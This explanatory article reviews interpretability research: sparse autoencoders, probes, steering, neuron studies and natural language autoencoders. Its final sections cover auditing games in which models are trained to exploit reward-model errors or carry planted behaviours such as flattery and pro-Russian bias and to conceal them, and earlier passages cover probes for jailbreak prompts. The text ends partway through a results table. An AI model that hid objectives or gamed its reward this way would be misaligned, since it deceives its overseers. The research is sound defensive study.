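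The TopK result shows that an SAE can find the true features under favourable conditions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on active features allows fewer other solutions. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features, although its matches to the true features were far from perfect. However, Korznikov and colleagues suspect that TopK's advantage comes from the artificial set-up, since it did not carry over to their tests on real activations.

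### Comparing trained SAEs with partly random ones

For those tests, Korznikov and colleagues mainly used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. The first had a frozen decoder, so its dictionary stayed a set of random directions. The second had a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The third had a frozen encoder, so random numbers largely determined which inputs activated each feature.

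If the usual scores measure whether an SAE has found the model's features, ordinary SAEs should win easily. On interpretability, they scored 0.90 and the partly random ones 0.87. This score is the accuracy of a language model that reads a feature's label and guesses which passages activate it, where guessing at random would give 0.5. Probing measures how well the single best feature detects a known concept, such as the topic of a news story, and random guessing again gives 0.5. Editing measures whether a change to the features can alter one fact, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan, without disturbing others, such as the language people speak there. The results for BatchTopK were:

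| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's abstract reports that its baselines match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But those scores come from different baselines, the frozen decoder for probing and the soft-frozen decoder for editing, and neither did well on both tasks.

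The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds, because its constraint leaves plenty of room for learning. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to a useful direction, whereas two random directions in this model's activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But when Korznikov and colleagues raised the required similarity to 0.95, the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

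The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The fully random dictionary scored 0.55, only slightly better than that. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Training therefore improves the features, but a high score can come largely from other things, such as having many dictionary entries to choose from. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict against SAEs, and ask researchers to report how far a new SAE beats partly random versions of itself.

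### Features that change or go missing

Training an SAE starts from random numbers set by a seed. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Paulo and Belrose whose title gives its main finding, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* adds that teams who mapped the same model reported different results. If one run produces a feature for parental leave and another does not, whether the feature appears depends partly on the seed, so an auditor should train several SAEs before relying on it. Agreement between runs would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the same training objective can push every run towards the same misleading combination.

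Klotz and colleagues describe another problem, absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some inputs where it should, and more specialised features activate instead. Chanin and colleagues studied it in *A is for absorption* (2025).

The sparsity penalty can produce absorption. Suppose a model that ranks job applications represents parental leave with one number and being a father with another, so a father who took leave has the activation (1, 1). Rebuilding this activation from the entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) takes a total strength of 2, but a single "paternity leave" entry at (0.71, 0.71) needs only about 1.4, so training favours that entry. The "parental leave" feature then stays inactive for fathers who took leave. Its most typical examples all mention parental leave, so the label looks right, but an employer who monitors the feature will miss all of these fathers.

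A feature can also become inactive when a text is reworded. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased texts and checked whether the same TopK SAE features stayed active in GPT-2. Rare features, those active on 0.5% to 5% of activations, stayed active 64.5% of the time when the SAE kept 32 features per activation. When it kept 128, they stayed active 49.7% of the time, even though the reconstruction error fell.

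The cause seems to be TopK's strict cutoff. A feature barely above the cutoff can lose its place to a competitor after a small change in the activation. Features closest to the cutoff dropped out in 94.1% of cases, and those farthest from it in 0.6%. Huang and colleagues used extra training to keep rare features ranked above their competitors, which raised the rate at which they stayed active by about 9 percentage points. They also note that some rare features may track particular words, in which case they should drop out when a paraphrase replaces those words.

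### Tests against human annotations

Klotz and colleagues tested SAE features against concepts that people had marked in pictures. For an attribute such as "striped belly" on a bird, their program finds the feature whose active pictures best match the pictures marked with that attribute. It then adds features as long as they improve the match, since an SAE may use one feature for stripes and another for bellies. A larger SAE has more features that could match by chance, so the researchers subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

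A feature may still match an attribute only because the two often appear together in the images. If striped birds usually sit on branches, a "branch" feature will match "striped belly" quite well. The researchers therefore made pairs of synthetic images that differ in one attribute, such as a plain or striped belly, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as expected.

These were the only measures in the study that reliably distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, which is good evidence that training on image models produces features closer to human concepts. Bigger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but their features tended to respond less reliably when the attribute changed, and Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate sizes.

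The tests depend on the list of annotations, so they give no credit to a feature for something the network uses but nobody annotated. Changing the picture shows that a feature responds to stripes, but not that the network uses the feature to name the bird.

### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the concepts, and the model predicts the answer from its scores for them. But a concept's score can also carry other information, which researchers call leakage. For example, a model might give a bone spur a score of 0.8 in X-rays from one hospital and 0.9 in X-rays from another. A doctor reads both as "bone spur present", but the second part of the model, which turns scores into an answer, can learn to use the difference to tell the hospitals apart. If one hospital sees sicker patients, that improves the model's predictions.

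Joint training makes leakage easier because both parts of the model can adapt to each other. Leakage may explain why correcting the concept values slightly increased the error in one of Koh and colleagues' joint models, but a difference in scale alone could have a similar effect.

In sequential training, the second part of the model can still use extra information in the predicted concept scores. It can't learn to do this if it is trained only on values that radiologists recorded. Rounding the scores to yes or no means they can carry less extra information, but it also discards the model's uncertainty. An auditor can look for leakage by trying to predict something like the hospital from the concept scores. If this works much better than predicting it from the recorded values, the scores contain information beyond the concepts they are named after.

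### False details in NLA descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied why NLAs get themes right more often than details by having another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, compare claims in the descriptions with the original text. For example, one description of a text about Korean history correctly mentioned the records of the Joseon dynasty but also named a specific source that was not in the text.

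The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, while the reconstructions improved. A false detail can still help to rebuild an activation. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still conveys the dynasty. Deleting true claims from the descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but relevant claims damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones. These differences were too noisy to test any single claim reliably.

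The researchers also checked whether the descriptions contained a private code between the two models. Paraphrasing the descriptions, changing their order or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

Claims about what a model is thinking are harder to check than claims about the text it is reading. A reader can check the text for a king that a description mentions, but not for the model's suspicion that it is being tested. The verbaliser could make a plausible inference that the model under study never made. The warm start may encourage this, because the verbaliser began by imitating summaries in which another model, as instructed, guessed what a language model must be "thinking about" at that point in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown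 biases.

### Can people read neurons without decomposing them?

Neurons are part of the network itself, so analysts who study them directly don't need to worry about an SAE's reconstruction error or random seed. The usual objection is that most neurons respond to too many unrelated things. Cammarata argues in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this objection is mostly wrong. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped produce some of the early evidence he now disputes.

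For example, one neuron in an early image network responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a pointed, V-like shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These cases make the V-shape label more convincing than a description that fits only cats and cars.

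Cammarata blames much of the mixing in that network's later layers on its architecture. When he trained a version with the same size and data but more modern design features, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as cars in general. They did not pack unrelated concepts together, although superposition predicts that they would.

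He attributes most of the remaining mixing to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts to detect related patterns during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activity, counted separately) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

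Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. But thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that going from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times reports a closer one, in which Cammarata re-examined 500 random neurons in GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% have one main meaning. The increase from 1.7% to about 70% is still large, although better tools and a more generous standard could both have contributed.

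The main dispute is over the standard for saying a neuron has a single meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but thinks its definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. One analyst may see "diy" and "do it yourself" as one job with an offshoot, while another may count two jobs. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on such choices and on whether weak activations count, but he thinks the reasons things share a neuron are more important. Scoring random directions the same way, as Korznikov and colleagues did for SAEs, would help show how much of the 90% comes from flexible labels.

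Even if nearly every neuron has a clear meaning, the network may also represent concepts as patterns across many neurons. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can respond to several things without superposition, for example when concepts have perpendicular directions that don't line up with individual neurons. So studying single neurons isn't enough to determine how a network stores a concept like "this is a test". Nanda raises a related worry in Hindustan Times that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with one for socks.

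Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis. If he is right, analysts have less reason to start with an SAE, but they still have to test their labels and work out what neurons do in combination. Anthropic has tested how useful neurons are as practical tools, but that is a separate question.

### What steering and ablation can settle

Steering and ablation (removing a feature from the activation) can show that a direction affects the model's behaviour, but not that the direction functions as a single concept in the model's computation.

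For example, in the eye-scan network with the activation (3, 4), the first number represents bleeding and the second fatty deposits. Suppose the later layers use only the bleeding value, and an SAE has produced the feature "diabetic damage" with the direction (0.6, 0.8). Adding 5 units of this feature raises the bleeding value by 3, so the network predicts more severe disease. Removing the feature changes the activation to (0, 0), so the predicted severity falls. "Diabetic damage" passes both tests, even though the network uses only bleeding.

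The analyst has to vary the parts separately to tell these explanations apart. If adding fatty deposits alone has no effect, "diabetic damage" is the wrong name for what the network uses. But this test only works if the analyst has thought of the alternative, and a feature in a real model may overlap with thousands of others.

The wording of an intervention can also make a result look stronger than it is. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered a poem from "rabbit" to "mouse", the edited description already contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. They therefore ran a better test, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model with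 the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered it with a random direction. Because the edit changed the reason for the answer without naming the answer, this result makes it more plausible that the description captured something the model used. However, the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

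A failed intervention is also difficult to interpret. In the poem experiment, the researchers also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning. An intervention can fail because the concept is in another layer or spread over several tokens, or because the reconstruction is too poor. An auditor who removes one feature and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the model ignores the concept. In the job applications example, removing the "parental leave" feature would leave the ranking of fathers unchanged even if the model penalises every father who took leave, because the feature was never active for them.

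## Do they beat simpler tools when the concept is already known?

A method can be useful even if it doesn't recover the concepts a network uses. If an SAE feature caught dangerous requests more reliably than a linear probe, for example, a company would have good reason to use it. Researchers have therefore compared SAEs with simpler tools on two practical tasks that start with a concept someone has already named. Detection means determining whether a text shows the concept, and steering means making a model bring it into its answers.

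### Detection under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of the Google model that Korznikov and colleagues tested, and collected the activation at the last token. To build an SAE probe, they picked the SAE features whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a linear classifier only on those strengths. They compared it with an ordinary linear probe and four other standard classifiers, all trained directly on the activations.

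With plenty of clean data, a linear probe needs little help. Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAEs to have an edge when the data were poor, because a classifier that can only choose among meaningful concepts has fewer ways to latch onto accidents in the training examples. They tried four difficult conditions:

- Scarce data: as few as two training examples.
- Class imbalance: a share of "yes" examples anywhere from 5% to 95%.
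- Label noise: up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Shifted data: eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for example because they were in another language or named cartoon characters instead of historical figures.

A researcher who tries many SAEs and reports the best test score will find some wins by luck. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imagined a practitioner with a "quiver" of methods, who tries them all on validation data (examples set aside for choosing a method), picks the best, and only then scores it on the test data. They calculated the practitioner's test score with and without SAE probes in the quiver. The score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random "yes" example higher than a random "no" example. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

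With plentiful, balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would have fallen slightly as a result. With scarce or unbalanced data, the practitioner would have picked SAE probes for up to 40 tasks, without meaningful improvement at any level of difficulty. For noisy and shifted data, the validation examples would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with a linear probe. The linear probe did better on average in both conditions.

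In one of the failures, the SAE had a feature that detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations of the same sentences, its AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all. An analyst who read only the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no reason to expect this drop.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that use every token of a text instead of only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this, the share of tasks on which SAE probes did better than the baseline rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the baseline use every token too, with a probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily. The share fell to 8.7%, so more than half of the apparent wins had come from a weak baseline. Anthropic's result came from one dataset, which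 Kantamneni and colleagues did not have, so it may still be a real exception.

An SAE feature did have an advantage in one case. In a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a single feature's predictions repeatedly differed from the labels, and the labels often looked wrong. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote contradicted 25% of the labels. On sentences with wrong labels, the feature did considerably better than a linear probe. This is partly because the probe had learned from labels with the same kind of mistakes, while the SAE had learned without labels. Across all the sentences, the two were about equally accurate.

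Better SAEs might change this result, but when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, they found only a slight upward trend on this measure, too small to distinguish from chance. They also point out that even a dictionary of a model's true concepts might help a probe only a little, so a poor result here does not prove that the features are wrong.

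### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task closer to the work of a safety team. They tested whether probes could detect that a user wants to do harm, including when the prompt contains a jailbreak (wording designed to get round a model's refusals).

The hard part of the test was a set of 3,850 prompts from sources not used in training. It included jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmless prompts that looked harmful. In training, for example, the researchers had asked the model how many words a dangerous request contained. In the new set, they asked it to repeat such a request in capital letters or list synonyms for its key words.

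The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on prompts like those in training and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Single SAE features did worse. Combinations of several features nearly matched the probe on familiar prompts but fell behind it on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

One cause is that the SAE loses information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the originals, the AUC fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The dictionary may also lack some relevant concepts, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right.

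SAEs did help the linear probe, though, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, some of the harmless prompts were questions, while all the harmful ones were instructions. The team noticed this because one of the SAE features that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. They removed this and other differences before the final test. Otherwise, the linear probe might also have learned to detect question marks.

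Smith and colleagues decided to put less work into basic research on SAEs. They did not think their own result was enough to justify this, but they were concerned that several groups had looked for tasks on which SAEs clearly beat good baselines and had found few. They cite similar results from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than SAE probes did. They still wanted to keep SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating failures that nobody understands, but thought researchers had probably invested too much in them.

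They were also surprised by how well the linear probe worked, and they expect that developers could already use such probes to monitor advanced models with little extra computation. A linear probe only computes one weighted sum of numbers that the model has already calculated. However, an AUC of 0.999 doesn't show that a monitor is good enough, because most of its alarms can still be false when harmful prompts are rare. For example, a probe with about that AUC might catch 99% of harmful prompts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If 100 out of a million prompts are harmful, it will catch 99 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be right. Someone has to read the false alarms or build a second check to remove them.

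### Steering towards a known concept

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on 500 concepts. The concepts came from automatically written labels for SAE features in two Gemma models, so each concept was supposed to have a matching SAE feature. A language model wrote texts with and without each concept, and the methods that needed training got 144 examples per concept.

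In the steering test, the model received an ordinary instruction, and each method was used to bring the concept into the answer. Another language model gave the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. An answer rated 2, 1 and 2 scores 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any of the three scores 0. A method therefore can't score well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" regardless of the instruction.

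The average results for some of the methods were:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

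Prompting here means asking a language model whether the concept is present, or telling the model to include it. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small number of added weights. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detecting the concept and adding it to the output.

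The low detection score of 0.695 comes from using the feature whose label supplied the concept. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used the training examples to find the best feature, the score rose to 0.917. The SAE often contained a good detector, but the label was attached to a different feature. Wu and colleagues accept that the SAE's poor results partly reflect these automatic labels. But even 0.917 was barely above the score of a classifier that only counts words, so there was little need to look inside the model to detect many of these concepts.

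For steering, choosing the feature with examples did not help. The difference between detection and steering was even clearer for the linear probe, which was among the best detectors but one of the worst steering methods.

A method can also steer well but detect poorly. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports a test of a shift adapter, a small trained add-on, on the 500 concepts. The adapter steered Gemma-2-2B almost as well as LoRA did, but as a detector it had an AUC of only 0.571, little better than guessing. A developer with a reliable probe for a dangerous behaviour therefore can't assume that subtracting the probe's direction will remove the behaviour.

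Prompting has an advantage in this test because developers train language models to follow instructions, and "mention the Golden Gate Bridge" is an easy one. Prompting's lead was larger on the bigger of the two models. It is still the right baseline for this task, because it takes almost no effort and is what a developer would try first. It would be less relevant for a concept that a model is trained to avoid, or when a user is trying to make the model ignore its instructions.

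### Why a later study got better results

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, May 2026) is a partial rebuttal. In its tests on the larger Gemma model, SAE features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline for several groups of concepts. The paper's full title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines". The new SAE scores are far above those of difference in means but still below those of prompting.

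The main change was in how features were labeled. Jørgensen and Hansen used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured the share of each post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They discarded any tag with fewer than 50 posts and any feature that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

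This also changed the task. In AxBench, the list of concepts was fixed first, and the SAE was tested on steering towards each one, however poor its feature for that concept was. Jørgensen and Hansen chose which concepts to test based on the quality of the match. The AxBench result is more relevant to an employer who wants to steer a model away from penalising parental leave, because the employer can't swap parental leave for whichever concept the SAE represents best.

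The features that Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure selected steered better than random ones even with the old automatic labels, so the selection helped apart from the new labels. The method also worked at a layer and on four sites that they had not used to tune it, so the improvement is probably not just due to tuning.

The comparison with LoRA is less reliable because LoRA's score was taken from AxBench, and LoRA was not trained on the new concepts. Prompting improved with the new labels, perhaps because a label like "baseball" is easier to understand than an automatically generated description of a feature. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, in which case the SAE would no longer match it.

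Jørgensen and Hansen also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, from 20 possible values. They present this as a change from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues' AxBench paper describes choosing the best strength for each concept. Wu and colleagues based each choice on only five instructions, compared with 20 in the later study, so their choices may have been less reliable. The studies also changed the activations differently, with AxBench adding a feature's direction to the activation and Jørgensen and Hansen fixing the feature at a chosen strength.

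Even so, they don't recommend steering with features in products. They call it "controlled damage" to the model and think it is useful mainly in research. For example, if steering with a feature makes the model talk about baseball, that is some evidence that "baseball" is the right label. Wu and colleagues measured one form of this damage and found that, with every method, stronger steering made the model worse at following its instructions.

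### Do clearer features or plain neurons work better?

If interpretable features also steered better, analysts could use the quality of a label to choose a feature. Jørgensen and Hansen report that *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang et al., 2025) found some correlation between interpretability and steering, strongest in JumpReLU SAEs that use few features for each activation. Their own results are mixed. Features they chose only for how well they matched a tag steered surprisingly well, which supports the link, but SAEs with few active features had little advantage over others.

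A correlation across many features may not help much in choosing between two of them. Researchers writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread collected ten groups of three to five features with similar descriptions. In each group, only one feature had an effect on a given prompt when they reversed its strength. For the question "What is the color of a sapphire?", three features all seemed to be about blue, but closer inspection showed that they differed and that one was not specific to blue. The researchers picked these groups because they were confusing, so they do not show how common the problem is.

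Single neurons are an even simpler tool, and some dictionary features may just duplicate them. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examines transcoders, which are related to SAEs but learn to reproduce what one block of a network computes instead of reconstructing an activation. Many of the transcoders' features each duplicated a single neuron, activating on the same inputs and having the same effect. Only these features reappeared when the researchers repeated the training from a different random start. An analyst who relies on one of them could have used the neuron directly, without training a transcoder.

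The other transcoder features varied from run to run, but they included many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represented. An earlier study by Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE features were worse than neurons at keeping different geographic facts apart. Kantamneni and colleagues cite this as one of the few published failures of SAEs at the time.

For detection, though, a single neuron has the same disadvantage as a single SAE feature. A linear probe trained on a layer's neurons can put all its weight on one of them if that works best, so with enough good training data the probe should do at least as well as the neuron on similar texts. The neuron's advantages are that it needs no labelled training examples and that an analyst can inspect it. It might also be more robust than a probe when examples are few or the texts change, but the failure of SAE features under the same conditions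 is a reason not to assume this.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that we can learn little from these failures about what SAEs do best. Detection and steering take a concept as input. Peng and colleagues think SAEs are much stronger when the concept is the output, meaning that the analyst has a question but does not know which concept will answer it. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, an editor may know what surprise is but not that surprising headlines get more clicks.

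Their main example is a 2025 study led by Movva, who also co-led *Position*. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked the features that best predicted how many readers engaged with a headline, and had a language model name them. Each name became a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement". The SAE produced more hypotheses that held up statistically than several simpler methods did, including topic models and asking a language model for ideas. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful.

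Peng and colleagues also give a reason why a flawed feature does less harm in this kind of work. Once an analyst has the idea that protests matter, someone can mark which headlines mention protests and test the idea without the SAE. The test is unaffected even if the feature missed a third of those headlines, whereas a monitor using the same feature would miss a third of the cases it was meant to catch.

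They attribute the weakness on known concepts to lost information. An SAE's features are calculated from the activation, so they can't contain anything about the text that the activation does not. Smith and colleagues' test supports this, since their probes did worse on activations rebuilt by the SAE. But the loss of information doesn't prove that SAEs must do worse, because features could hold less information and still make the relevant part easier to find. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped this would happen with small datasets, but experiments found that it didn't.

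The distinction fits most of the evidence. Smith and colleagues had specified harmful intent as a concept, and their SAEs did worse than a linear probe at detecting it. But the SAEs also revealed the problem with question marks, which nobody had been looking for. The distinction also helps explain why Jørgensen and Hansen got better results than AxBench, since they took their concepts from the SAE.

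In some tests, though, SAEs did better than other methods on concepts known in advance. Kantamneni and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both cite a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues, in which removing SAE features was better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in programming. For grammatical correctness, one SAE feature did better than a probe on mislabelled sentences. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that good results with known concepts are becoming more common and say they don't mean to rule them out.

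Researchers can also make discoveries with simple tools. In one of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks, separating text by people from text by ChatGPT, the best SAE features responded to punctuation. This led the researchers to notice that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They later found that they could have learned this by running an ordinary linear probe over a large collection of other texts and checking which tokens it responded to most. But a probe gives only one direction, which may mix several cues that an SAE can list separately.

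Whether the dictionary has a clean feature for the concept may better explain the whole pattern. Smith and colleagues suspect that regular expressions are simple enough for an SAE to capture easily, and they note that in Kantamneni and colleagues' study, SAEs did better on simple tasks for which one feature was highly relevant. Someone who starts with a concept has to accept whatever feature the dictionary has for it, and there may be no good one for something like harmful intent. This matters less in exploration, where one can use the good features and ignore the rest.

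On this view, SAEs and probes suit different stages of the same job. If a hospital's analysts use an SAE and find that a model responds to the style of a particular clinic's notes, they can collect examples of that style and train a linear probe to detect it. But gaps in the SAE's dictionary also affect exploration, where they are harder to notice. A missing feature produces a low score in a detection test, so the analyst knows that something is wrong, but during exploration the concept is just absent from the list and the analyst has no reason to look for it.

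## Can they find behaviour hidden in a model?

Researchers can measure how much gaps in a dictionary matter with an auditing game, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and others try to find it. The investigators are in roughly the position of a hospital or regulator that suspects a problem with a model but doesn't know what to look for.

### A model with a secret objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set up such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Developers often train a language model using a reward model, a program that scores the language model's answers. The planted objective was to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

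The doctored model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that acquired this objective in two stages of training, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused it. In the first stage, its training texts included documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper that listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and some were dangerous, such as an aversion to answers that send people to a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

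*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that, in an open copy of the game, outside reviewers can't recognise the reward model's preferences from the model's answers alone, because those preferences are invented. A chocolate omelette, for example, is odd, but nothing about it suggests a reward model. The model in that copy also never reported exploiting the reward model in a simple test that prompted it to report problems with its own answers.

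Four human teams investigated the original model without knowing its objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). So an audit can uncover a hidden objective, but four results are too few to show which tools helped, and a team can't repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Anthropic therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents that can repeat the audit many times, as described in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025).

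Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that, in the repeated games, the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same texts as the model, including the documents about the invented paper, but they failed when the SAE's training texts left out those documents. The SAE may therefore have helped mainly by giving the agents a way to search for incriminating text.

A search engine for the training data is a simpler tool than concept decomposition. In a later version of the game, some agents could search only the texts from the first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented paper almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from the second stage and looked mostly there.

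### Finding the objective without the training data

An outside auditor may not have the training data, and a fault in a real model may not come from any particular document, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether agents could find the objective by other means. They trained an NLA and an SAE only on generic text. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the original game. It could talk to the doctored model and, depending on the test version, use the NLA, the SAE or a search of the training data.

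The agent wrote a final report, which Claude Opus 4.6 graded. To win, the agent had to establish that the model had knowledge of documented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Reporting only that the model adds chocolate to recipes was not enough.

Anthropic's own summary of the study, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that agents without training data won between 12% and 15% of the time when they had a natural language autoencoder (NLA). They won less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the answer, and found descriptions of this as a known reward model bias.

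SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. They had features for individual preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data, but not agents that could search only the first-stage texts. The NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found.

This is grade-three evidence for NLAs, at least in this one game, but the success rate is low. If attempts were independent, an auditor would need five or six for a better than even chance of a correct report, and would then have to pick it out from the wrong ones.

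The researchers also relied on an earlier study to decide where to place the NLA. That study had located a feature for reward model bias at a layer just before the middle of the model. The output of NLAs at a layer two thirds of the way through often included references to specific preferences but not to the reward model. An auditor who doesn't know the objective would have no such guide and might have to train NLAs at several layers, which is expensive.

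The NLA also began as a copy of the doctored model, so its weights already contained some information about the invented paper. The test is fair because an auditor of a real model would also start from a copy, but this means the method requires the model's weights. Anthropic calls the game "a toy model of misalignment" and says it interprets the results cautiously.

### AuditBench

A single planted objective may happen to suit one tool. To get a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

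Each behaviour was planted in four ways. The model learned it from either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and was then trained not to confess it by one of two methods. One method gave the model evasive answers to imitate. The other, called KTO, also penalised confessions.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and most versions also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

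Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. With prefilling, for example, the agent writes the first words of an answer ("My hidden goal is") and the model continues. The agent can also have the model write the user's next message, or continue plain text outside the chat format. White-box tools use the model's internals. The comparison included SAEs, steering, the logit lens (which converts an intermediate activation into the tokens it most favours) and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations). It did not include NLAs, which came out later.

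The overall results for some of the tools were:

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
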